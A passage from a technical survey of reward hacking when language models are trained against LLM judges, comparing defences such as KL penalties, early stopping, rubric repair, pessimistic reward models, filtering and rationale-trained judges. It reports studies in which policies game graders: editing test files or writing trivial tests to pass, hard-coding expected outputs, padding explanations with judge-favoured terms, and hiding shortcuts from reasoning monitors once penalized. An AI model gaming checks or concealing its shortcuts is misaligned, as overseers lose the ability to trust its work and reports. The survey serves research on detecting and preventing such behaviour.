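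The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares responses in pairs, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policies based on the other two models did not do as well there.

The decomposition of the score shows why the gold score gave no warning. Leaving out noise, the gap between the training judge's score $J$ and the gold score $G$ is

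$$J - G = (r_{\text{true}} + B_J) - (r_{\text{true}} + B_G) = B_J - B_G.$$

The gap between the two judges' scores reveals a bias only if the judges don't share it. The reasoning judges had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b, and they probably learned its weaknesses too. That would also explain why, when Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges with RL alone, without teaching them to imitate that reasoning, the policies fooled only the judge they were trained against and the gold score fell as usual.

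The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge safer to train on. Human judges, such as the professional annotators who compared stories for Motwani and colleagues, are less likely to share a language model's weaknesses. The clean score in CHERRL has the same limitation as the gold score here because both come from language models.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty is the traditional defence, and theory suggests that it works better against rare exploits than against common habits. If the developer trains on the judge's score $J$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{J/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 0.05$, a net gain of 0.5 points multiplies the odds of an exploit by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A habit that appears in 1% of the starting policy's responses then appears in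 99.6% of them, but an exploit that starts at one in a million responses reaches only about 2%. The penalty also holds back good responses that were rare at the start.

The experimental results are mixed, roughly as this would suggest. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, using a program rather than a judge as the grader. The model could satisfy the grader by supplying its own meaningless test, but never did so before this training. The table gives results under the system prompt used in training, which tells the model to act as a programmer.

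| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty stopped the hacking but also removed most of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues got better results by applying the penalty only to responses that the model writes without the programmer prompt. This leaves the policy freer to change under the training prompt, but it still prevented hacking there. They suggest that preserving the model's default behaviour makes it less likely to try the exploit, so RL has little to reinforce. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the drop in hacking is much more certain than the difference in accuracy.

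The KL penalty did worse when the judge was a language model. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the gold score fell in every case. They note that the 2022 experiments also found no measurable improvement in the gold score from a KL penalty. In the fiction experiments described earlier, a KL penalty removed nearly all of the improvement on one benchmark.

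### Stopping at the peak

If the gold score peaks and then falls, a developer can keep the policy from the peak. In the runs with non-reasoning judges, this would have avoided the worst of the over-optimization. But it doesn't correct the judge, and the policy may already have learned some undesirable behaviors before the peak. Stopping after a fixed number of steps can't replace measuring the gold score, because the onsets in CHERRL ranged from step 68 to step 478.

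Keeping the version with the highest gold score works only if the gold score doesn't share the judge's errors. With the reasoning judges, the gold score was still rising while the policy refused nearly everything, so a developer who waited for the peak would have kept one of the worst versions.

When no gold score is available, a developer can look for hacking in the training logs. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late responses, proposes a possible shortcut and then searches for the step where it began. The agent had only the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores. It placed the onset within 16 steps in five of the six CHERRL runs and was 82 steps off in the sixth. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

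The policy's written reasoning can also reveal shortcuts, but penalizing what it reveals can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a run that accidentally penalized the model's reasoning for shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Repairing the rubric or the judge

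Liu and colleagues found that more detailed rubrics did not stop policies from hacking their 14-billion-parameter judge. They had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt and gave it to the judge, both when they trained the judge and when they trained the policy. The judge's agreement with the gold scores rose slightly, from 87.8 to 89.7.

The model that wrote these rubrics had not seen anyone try to exploit them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead test each rubric for exploits before RL begins. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but is still bad, and another confirms that it is bad. A third model then revises the rubric, and the revision is accepted only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion. The cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, a rubric checks only that a response names Paris as the capital of France,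 so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the rubric is revised.

The repaired rubrics ranked the better of two responses higher in 77.1% of cases, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Yang and colleagues then used the repaired rubrics to train three policies with GRPO and measured each in five ways. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons. In the other two, a competing method scored higher only before the benchmark corrected for length and formatting, which suggests that its policy gained partly by padding its answers.

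This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the experiments didn't track a gold score during training, and GPT-4.1 graded all the final results. Better criteria also don't help when the judge wrongly marks a response as meeting them. In the bread example, a criterion against invented sources is useless if the judge can't detect that the article in response B doesn't exist.

Blocking known flaws one at a time does little. Lyu and colleagues repeated four training runs, each with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the policy exploited the same other pattern as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited another one instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later. A developer should at least fix first the flaws whose patterns the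 policy writes most often, and check the other patterns again after each fix. Measuring how often the policy writes each pattern took about 4,000 responses, roughly 5% of what one training run generates.

### Pessimistic reward models

A developer can also train the source of the score to distrust responses that look too good. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this for reward models learned from preference data. Their method, PET, samples 64 responses to a prompt and picks the one with the highest score, which is where an overestimate is most likely. It then lowers that score relative to the score of a reference policy's response. With $V_r(\pi)$ for the average score that reward model $r$ gives to policy $\pi$, the objective is

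$$\min_r \; V_r(\pi_{\text{best of 64}}) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + c\,\mathcal{L}(r).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}(r)$ measures how badly the reward model predicts the original preferences, and $c$ sets its weight. Without this term, the reward model could satisfy the objective by giving low scores to good responses too.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of online posts. A language model compared the policy's summaries with human ones.

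| Reward model | Win rate with a KL penalty | Win rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Replacing the KL penalty with pessimism improved the best result here by only 0.6 points. The gain was larger on a task of writing positive film reviews, where the same score was used to generate the preferences and to evaluate the results. PET reached 98.3, compared with 91.8 for an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty.

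The policy with the 40.8% win rate had a KL divergence of 114 from its starting point, compared with 9.2 for the ordinary model with a penalty. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't by itself indicate hacking, and penalizing it can rule out good policies. However, the policies and reward models had only about a billion parameters. The approach also requires changing the scoring model's weights, so a developer who uses a large general-purpose model as a fixed judge can't apply it directly.

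## How far supervised fine-tuning limits that exploitation

A developer who can't retrain the judge can still choose a training method that is less likely to exploit the judge's errors. Filtered fine-tuning trains the policy only to imitate existing responses, not to keep raising the judge's score. But the judge still selects those responses, so its errors affect what the policy imitates.

### One round of filtering

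Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's responses has some flaw, and the developer keeps a share $a$ of all responses. At worst, the filter keeps every flawed response, so

$$P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{kept}) = \frac{P(\text{flaw and kept})}{P(\text{kept})} \le \frac{p}{a}.$$

If the developer keeps a quarter of the responses, as in the bread example, no flaw can become more than four times as common. In the earlier example of RL with a KL penalty, the odds of an exploit could grow 22,000-fold. If the developer keeps a fraction $a$ of the responses, a policy that fits them exactly writes each one with $1/a$ times its old probability and never writes the others. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is therefore $-\log a$, or 1.39 nats at 25%. The divergence is smaller if the judge sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects the same response.

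*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the same limit for quantilization, which ranks demonstrations by score and imitates only the top fraction $a$. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in 2016 with a guarantee that if flaws the score misses lower the quality of the original responses by $k$ points on average, they lower the quality of the selected ones by at most $k/a$. With $k = 0.1$ and $a = 0.25$, that is 0.4 points. The guarantee fails if the score also misses large merits, because hidden merits in the discarded responses could offset severe harm in the selected ones when the average is taken.

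Carey tested quantilization, which here meant imitating only the best-scoring human demonstrations, on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad scores. In one, a robot had to hop forward, but the score measured only how far it leaned, so the RL agent leaned forward and fell over. In all three tasks, the RL agent got a high score but did badly at the real task, and quantilization worked better. But quantilization clearly beat imitating *all* the demonstrations in only one task, and did somewhat worse in the other two. With a bad score, filtering the demonstrations may be safe mainly because it changes so little.

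The limit also depends on the prompt. A judge may accept 25% of responses overall but only 1% on a hard problem. A flaw could become up to 100 times as common in responses to that problem. If the policy can't solve the problem at all, the judge is wrong whenever it accepts a response.

### Repeated rounds and best-of-n

Most of this protection disappears when the developer repeats the cycle. Suppose a flaw appears in 1% of responses and always ranks in the top quarter. If the developer keeps the top quarter each time, the flaw's share rises to 4%, 16% and 64% in three rounds, and after a fourth, every response could have the flaw. If the developer keeps a fraction $a$ of responses each round, $k$ rounds can multiply the flaw's share by at most $1/a^k$, and the KL divergence is at most $-k\log a$.

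A fixed threshold slows the growth somewhat. If flawed responses always pass it and other responses keep passing at their initial rate of about 24%, the share of flawed responses rises to 4%, 15% and then 41% over three rounds. Tayal and colleagues warn that repeated filtering may amplify biases when the same model writes and judges the responses.

Keeping the best of $n$ responses has a similar limit. The winner can have the flaw only if at least one of the $n$ responses has it, so the flaw's share is at most

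$$1-(1-p)^n \le np.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, bound the KL divergence with an integral that works out to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The table gives these limits for a flaw that starts at 1%.

| Selection | Highest possible share of the flaw | Highest possible KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter, one round | 4% | 1.39 |
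| Top quarter, three rounds | 64% | 4.16 |
| Best of 4 | 3.9% | 0.64 |
| Best of 64 | 47% | 3.17 |
| Best of 128 | 72% | 3.86 |

With an exact fit, three rounds of best-of-4 produce the same policy as one round of best-of-64. The table also shows that a small KL divergence does not rule out a particular flaw, since 3 or 4 nats are enough to make a rare flaw common.

### Tests with flawed scorers

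Xu and colleagues used the same ordinary reward model for best-of-n and RL in their summarization experiment, so the two methods can be compared directly. Their fine-tuned starting model won 25.6% of comparisons with human summaries.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 28.4% |
| Best of 32 | 32.0% |
| Best of 64 | 32.0% |
| Best of 128 | 34.2% |
| RL with a KL penalty | 40.2% |
| RL without one | 7.2% |

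RL without a penalty reached a KL divergence of 192.6, about 50 times the limit for best-of-128. Best-of-n did no visible harm at these sizes, but it gained less than RL with a penalty. Xu and colleagues selected responses at inference time and didn't train on them. SFT on the selected responses would presumably do about as well as best-of-n if it fitted them closely.

Best-of-n can still over-optimize, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. This happens because the highest of many scores tends to be an overestimate, much as the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the item's value (the winner's curse). The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the true quality of the selected responses has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but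 it also covers cases in which quality rises throughout.

In one test, the scores of 60,000 responses to a single prompt were altered so that, among the top scorers, better responses scored lower. As $n$ increased, the true quality of the best-of-n choice first rose and then fell. Even when only the top 5% had the wrong order, a softer selection rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring responses beat best-of-n by about 10% from around $n = 50$. This is because best-of-n picks from the top 5% more often as $n$ grows: about a third of the time with 8 responses, and 92% of the time with 50. A filter that keeps the top quarter takes only a fifth of its data from the top 5%, however many responses the policy writes. A lenient threshold is therefore safer than picking the single best of many when the judge's highest scores are the least reliable.

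Khalaf and colleagues also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. In some cases, quality again peaked and then fell. When a small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, it was best not to select at all. They propose finding the best $n$ from a sample of responses that have both ordinary and gold scores. This requires collecting gold scores only once, but the best $n$ may change when the policy or the judge changes.

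The closest evidence on repeated training comes from RL. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in which they collected new preferences on the policy's latest responses, retrained the reward model and then trained the policy. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but didn't disappear, and for most methods the gains faded after three rounds. Combining the preference data from all rounds worked best. Restarting from the original model was more robust than continuing from the previous round's weights, which often left policies unable to recover from early over-optimization.

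Filtered fine-tuning with a fixed judge lacks the main safeguard in this experiment, which is correcting the judge between rounds. Restarting from the original weights would probably also help less, because the training data would still contain the previous policy's flaws.

### Conditioning without a reward

Luo and colleagues argue that training on rationales avoids reward hacking because it uses no numerical rewards. Their feedback-conditional policy matched GRPO's accuracy but received lower scores from the judge. From this they infer that GRPO had learned to raise the judge's scores in ways that don't make answers more accurate.

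The data don't establish this, because the judge scored overall quality, including clarity and conciseness, while the benchmarks measured only whether the final answer was correct. GRPO's solutions may have been easier to read or had features that the judge overrates. Independently comparing solutions with equally correct answers could distinguish these explanations. Luo and colleagues also report no fall in GRPO's accuracy, so there is no sign of the over-optimization seen in other experiments. Their result does show that a policy can reach this accuracy without reaching GRPO's scores.

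Conditioning also has an amplification limit of its own. By the formula given earlier, asking for a response that earns rationale $c$ multiplies the probability of response $y$ by

$$\frac{p(c\mid x,y)}{P(c\mid x)} \le \frac{1}{P(c\mid x)}.$$

If the judge gives a certain kind of praise to a quarter of the responses, a flaw can become at most four times as common, just as with a filter. If only one response in a hundred gets that praise, the limit is 100 times. The judge's errors can therefore have a larger effect when the praise is rare. Over several online rounds, the limits multiply, as they do with repeated filtering.

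Luo and colleagues did find one runaway behaviour. When the favourable rationales in the prompts included praise for concision, solutions kept getting shorter during the online rounds, and the training loss became unstable. They suspect a feedback loop in which a policy prompted with "concise" writes a short solution, the judge's rationale correctly describes it as concise, and training strengthens the link between the word and short solutions, so the next round's solutions are even shorter. When they removed rationales that mentioned length, solutions grew steadily longer, as they often do in RL on mathematics.

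In this loop, the policy drifts because it trains on its own output and the rationale doesn't specify how short that output should be. This happens without any reward, and even when the judge makes no mistakes.

### Learning from a wrong explanation

A judge's wrong score can reinforce a bad response, and training on its wrong explanation can also teach the policy a false reason. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that gave 4 out of 5 to a software library that contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded all errors. The judge praised the error handling as "defensive".

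The training method determines what a policy would learn from this judgement. RL on the score would make similar code more common. Training the policy to predict the rationale would teach it to call discarded errors a safety feature, which might affect its advice as well as its code. A correction guided by the same judge could make code discard errors when it didn't before, and a filter using the judge's score would be unlikely to catch the change.

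The critique fine-tuning experiment showed that some errors in rationales are tolerable. Scattered mistakes may do little harm because the model doesn't learn the same thing from all of them. A judge that regularly praises discarded errors is more dangerous, because SFT trains the model on a consistent mistake just as it would on a fact.

A model trained on critiques paired with corrected answers may also learn to obey critics too readily, because following the critique is nearly always right in its training data. Tayal and colleagues warn that it may follow even wrong critiques. For example, if a user wrongly tells it that bread keeps best in the fridge, it may give up a correct answer.

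The order of the judge's output can affect this risk. If the score comes first, the judge may write a rationale to justify a number it has already chosen. Wahi had a judge rate 54 code repositories, and the number of scores that exactly matched the reference rose from 23 to 28 when the prompt asked for the rationale first. The gain is modest because the original prompt had reached 25 before several failed attempts to improve the rubric. Another model had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores. The test measured only the scores, but a rationale written first could influence the score that follows.

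Wahi's clearest case of hacking came from prompt optimization, without RL or SFT. One language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt of another, which reviewed documents and explained the problems it found. A judge compared these explanations with those of human reviewers and gave great weight to certain terms. The first model exploited this by changing the prompt so that every explanation began with standard text full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the reviewing model's precision in finding problems didn't change.

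This is a field report with small test sets, but the size of the jump and the unchanged precision make the explanation convincing. Any process that keeps whatever scores best can exploit a judge, even without updating the model's weights. If a developer then used the high-scoring explanations as SFT targets, the policy would learn the empty vocabulary directly.

### Small flaws that return in reinforcement learning

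A policy can seem fine after SFT and still exploit the reward in a later RL stage. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target or making the test always succeed. A separate check, not used in training, shows whether the solution is correct.

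OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions and sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter data, and 1.2% of these cheated. After supervised fine-tuning on this data, their models hardly ever cheated. The researchers then trained these models with GRPO, using the flawed test as the reward.

Without the SFT stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat during RL. With it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, cheated at rates of 80–90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its solutions. The SFT stage did not have this effect on some models, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated with or without it.

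These results are compatible with the amplification limit. The filter kept about 97% of the solutions, so it could hardly make cheating more common than it already was in o4-mini's output. But the limit compares the filtered data with the teacher's responses, so a student can still learn something it has never done. SFT made the student cheat just often enough for RL to reinforce it. Exposure predicts which flaw a policy exploits first for the same reason.

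More cheats in the SFT data led to earlier cheating in RL. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with three 3-billion-parameter models and 2,000 SFT examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time at all three shares, but got there sooner at the higher ones. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at cheating about 19% of the time with 5% cheats and roughly half the time with 10% or 20%.

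The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, cheating by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3% to 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. The model mostly cheated by writing the expected outputs into the code, a method absent from the SFT data. A language model identified these cases and agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers, so the rates are less certain than on the arithmetic task.

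Removing the cheats before SFT kept cheating near zero throughout RL, and the share of correct solutions rose to about 78%, the best result of any method tested. Removing them requires a reliable check, but only once and on a fixed dataset, so a developer might be able to use human review or a much stronger judge even if neither is practical during RL.

SFT can still increase cheating when every solution in the training data is honest. Azarbal describes a case in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. A model wrote code under a prompt that encouraged it to cheat on tests. The researchers kept only the honest solutions, removed the prompt and ran SFT on the solutions and their written reasoning. GPT-4o cheated more after this training. A policy that fitted the data exactly would never have cheated, so the amplification limit does not protect against this kind of generalization.

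The model probably learned to cheat from the reasoning in its training examples. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Azarbal checked many of the examples by hand, of which there were only 146, and removed two or three cheats that the automated judge had missed. Some cheats may have remained, but a multiple-choice version that needed no judge gave the same result. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after the training, but still more than after ordinary training on honest solutions.

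Kutasov and colleagues used much the same procedure to opposite effect. They generated Claude's responses under an instruction that encouraged honesty, then removed the instruction. In both experiments, a judge had checked the behaviour in every example, but the policy also learned from the reasoning around that behaviour.

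## Training the judge on rationales and the policy on its score

A developer can also train the judge on written rationales without showing them to the policy. An expert, who may be a person or an expensive model, writes rationales for a small sample of responses. A cheap judge learns from them to evaluate responses as the expert would, and the policy trains by RL on the judge's score. For the bread prompt, a food chemist might comment on a few hundred answers, and the judge would then score the many thousands that RL needs. The policy can't imitate a bad rationale it never sees, but it can still exploit any error the judge has learned.

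The expert's comments also go out of date as the policy's responses change. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, by Christine Ye and Joe Benton, therefore uses a loop:

1. The expert writes rationales for responses from the untrained policy, and the judge trains on them.
2. The policy trains on the judge's score for a few hundred steps.
3. The expert writes rationales for the policy's latest responses.
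4. The judge trains on the new rationales, and the loop returns to step 2.

### Stories and research plans

Ye and Benton tested this on two tasks, using a stronger model in place of the human expert. In the first, Qwen3-8B writes stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 is the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a proposal for research on AI alignment and plans the best first experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 is the expert. The expert writes a detailed critique, discusses what score the text deserves and then scores it from 0 to 100. The judge starts as a copy of the policy.

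For comparison, they also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the average expert score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. The share of this gain that another method achieves is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{untrained}}}{S_{\text{direct}} - S_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

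Here $S$ is the average score the expert gives a policy. The table shows this share for each kind of judge, and how many times fewer expert judgements the method needed than direct training did.

| Judge | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8% | 39% |
| Prompted with rubrics based on rationales | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more rationales | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |
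| Fine-tuned on fewer rationales | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

The untrained judge used the same grading prompt as the expert. Training the policy on its scores led to over-optimization within a few hundred steps. The table gives the result from the last check before the expert's score fell, so even this baseline needed the expert's scores to decide when to stop training.

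### Changing the judge's prompt

The method in the second row changes the judge's rubric but not its weights. For stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics, each from ten graded stories, and averaged the scores from the three that agreed best with the expert. Every 50 steps, they had the expert score 100 new stories and wrote new rubrics if their average score had clearly fallen.

The story run used about 3,000 expert judgements, mostly to choose between rubrics and watch for over-optimization rather than to write the rubrics. Updates after the first added little. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the untrained judge, perhaps because Haiku had already learned most of what they contained.

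Putting complete graded examples in the judge's prompt mostly did not help, except in a version for stories that gave each topic its own examples, which also recovered about 35%. It made no difference whether the expert read random responses or those where the judge seemed least reliable.

### Fine-tuning the judge

Fine-tuning the judge to reproduce the expert's full text worked much better. For stories, the largest runs began with 20,000 expert judgements and added 10,000 after every 800 steps of RL. The smallest began with 3,000 and added 1,500 after every 500 steps. For research plans, 3,000 judgements at the start and 1,500 more every 250 steps were enough to recover the whole gap.

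When Ye and Benton fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on only a few expert judgements, its scores agreed less with the expert's than they had before. They recommend a first batch of thousands of judgements.

A further test on stories showed that the later batches mattered too. It used the judge from each round to train a new policy from scratch. The judges from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the judge from the first round, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, did not. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories. The difference appeared after several hundred steps, when the new policy had begun to write differently.

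### Full rationales or scores alone

The most important comparison is between a story judge trained on full rationales and one trained only on scores. Ye and Benton trained the score-only judge on as many expert judgements as in their largest runs. The policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps in every round, whereas the judge trained on full rationales held up far longer, with 800 steps between updates. Each update restored the score-only judge's agreement with the expert on the latest stories, but the agreement soon fell again.

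They also tried the reverse, withholding the expert's scores. The judge read a story and the expert's critique, then wrote its own evaluation and score. They discarded evaluations that mentioned the critique and fine-tuned the judge to write the remaining ones from the story alone. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as when the judge also saw the expert's score. A human expert who finds it hard to score a story could therefore just write comments.

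The score-only judge produced a number directly from its internal state, while the others wrote an evaluation first. Some of the other judges' robustness could therefore come from reasoning before scoring rather than from the expert's rationales.

### Agreement with the expert

To compare judges without training a policy on each, Ye and Benton measure how strongly a judge's advantages correlate with the expert's among responses to the same prompt. Suppose that an RL step changes each response's probability in proportion to the judge's advantage $A_J$. With $A_E$ for the expert's advantage, before division by the standard deviation, and $\eta$ for the step size, the average expert score changes by about

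$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}[A_E A_J].$$

Any positive correlation should therefore help, but the expert's score sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive. The formula usually predicted further gains in these cases, possibly because stories can get worse suddenly, for example by becoming incoherent or far too long.

The bread responses show how a high correlation can hide an error. The judge that gave C an 8 instead of a 4 has a correlation of 0.80 with the correct scores, yet it rewards an order that readers can't follow. If the policy can produce that flaw easily, the flaw will become more common in its responses, and the correlation will fall.

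### Limits of the evidence

The experiments cover only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and runs that differed only in random seed varied noticeably. The comparison with the score-only judge uses only stories.

A larger limitation is that the expert is itself a model. Opus both wrote the rationales and measured the results, so recovering the whole gap means that Opus rated the texts as highly as those from a policy trained directly on its scores. Readers might not agree with those ratings. A judge that imitates Opus may also learn its blind spots, as the judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b probably did, and Opus's scores would not reveal them.

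### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Other experiments help to separate the value of rationales from the value of reasoning before scoring, because all of their judges write out their reasoning. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with each of two such judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The judges were about equally accurate at picking the better of two responses, with scores of 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other benchmarks while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse on them.

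In one example from the paper, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic response, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on verdicts like this could learn to add bullet points instead of showing sympathy. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match a reference rationale, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

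With only two judges, this result suggests but doesn't prove that bad reasons caused the decline. Lai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B as a judge with two different rewards. The first was 1 if the verdict was correct, and the second was 1 only if the rationale also matched the reference.

| Reward for the judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.1% | 40.0% |
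| Verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Verdict and rationale | 76.3% | 29.2% |

These results are also on HelpSteer3. Rewarding only the verdict made the judge slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. Policies trained on scores from judges rewarded for both verdict and reasons were also better, with gains in science, programming and instruction following. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales and checked whether the judge's reasons matched them, so a "wrong" reason is one that differs from Gemini's.

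Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used human rationales instead. They split each one into separate reasons, such as "exceeds the length limit", and had the judge list its own reasons in order of importance. With $n$ human reasons, the reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct verdict}] \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{matches}} P_k,$$

where $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match a human one. Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. The reward for a correct verdict is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the second and third match instead, it is 0.29, so the judge gains by putting the most important reasons first.

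One of their examples involves advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response, but o3 checked its length, while o3-mini relied on its heading, "Under 100 Characters". A policy could exploit a judge like o3-mini just by adding that heading.

Training with the combined reward raised the judge's match with human reasons from 25% to 37%, whereas training on verdicts alone lowered it. The judge trained with the combined reward was also more accurate, by 3 percentage points on one benchmark and 7 on another. When Wang and colleagues used this judge to train a policy, results in creative writing improved by 7%. Even the best existing models matched only about 40% of the human reasons.

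### Learning from one or two sentences

Human rationales are often short. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* trains a judge on one- or two-sentence comments from the people who compared the responses. The judge learns to match a copy of itself that is given the comment, as the policy does in SDPO.

The human comment matters most where the judge chooses its criteria. The passages that name and define criteria made up 17% of the tokens but accounted for 44% of the total difference between the judge and the informed copy. In one example, the judge assigned an 83% probability to naming "originality" as a criterion for a story. The comment stressed facts that a reader could verify, and the informed copy shifted towards words such as "correctness" and "fidelity".

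Matching the copy everywhere turned out not to be ideal. At some positions, the comment makes the copy more certain of one particular word. At others, it makes the copy consider several suitable words. The paper's explanation is that the first kind teaches the judge a phrase, while the second teaches it the idea. The final method therefore ranks positions by the change in entropy,

$$\Delta H_t = H_t(\text{without the comment}) - H_t(\text{with the comment}),$$

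and trains on only the lowest 30%, where the copy is least likely to have become more certain. For a judge with 30 billion parameters, average accuracy on two benchmarks was 82.5% with this selection and 80.2% without it. RL on the verdict alone reached 80.3%, so without the selection the comments brought no overall gain.

Training on comments beat RL on the verdict by 2 to 9 percentage points on subjective categories such as chat, but RL did about as well or better on mathematics, where the criterion is obvious.

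The paper used each judge to pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing in a knockout tournament, but didn't train a policy with it. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the picks with reference texts. The new judge's picks won 63.2% of these comparisons, against 55.6% for those of the judge trained by RL. Choosing among eight responses puts much less optimization pressure on a judge than hundreds of RL steps, so the result provides little evidence about reward hacking.

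### Fewer preference labels

Critiques can reduce the number of human comparisons a judge needs. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had language models write a critique of every response, then trained reward models to score the response and critique together. Reward models trained on 5,000 human comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques were more accurate than those trained on 200,000 comparisons without critiques, so one comparison with critiques was about as useful as 40 without.

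Critiques from a weak model could make the reward model worse, and even good ones didn't help a model already trained on many human preferences. Ye and colleagues also didn't train a policy, which would have taken a lot of compute because their reward model needs a new critique for every response it scores.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, removed that cost with a method called Critic-RM, in which the reward model writes its own critiques. For each pair of responses, the model writes several critiques with scores, and the method keeps the pair only if the average scores agree with the human preference. The model then trains on the loss

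$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 until the last pass over the data and then falls steadily. The model therefore spends several passes learning to write critiques but only one learning to score, because more passes on scoring would make it overfit. This improved accuracy by 3.7% to 7.3% over ordinary reward models and prompted judges. The filter checks only whether the scores agree with the human choice, so it can keep a critique that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason.

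### Critics trained to be useful

A rationale can be correct and match the expert's without helping anyone to fix the response. This doesn't matter if the policy learns only from the score, but it does if the rationale guides a revision. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, therefore reward a critic for the revisions that its critiques lead to. The policy revises its response $M$ times with critique $c$, and a judge compares each revision with the original. The critique's utility is

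$$U(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. Suppose the critic tells the policy to add an answer about the fridge to bread response D. If four of five revisions win and one ties, the utility is 0.9. The remark "thorough but incomplete" is just as true, but if it produces only two better revisions and three worse ones, its utility is 0.4.

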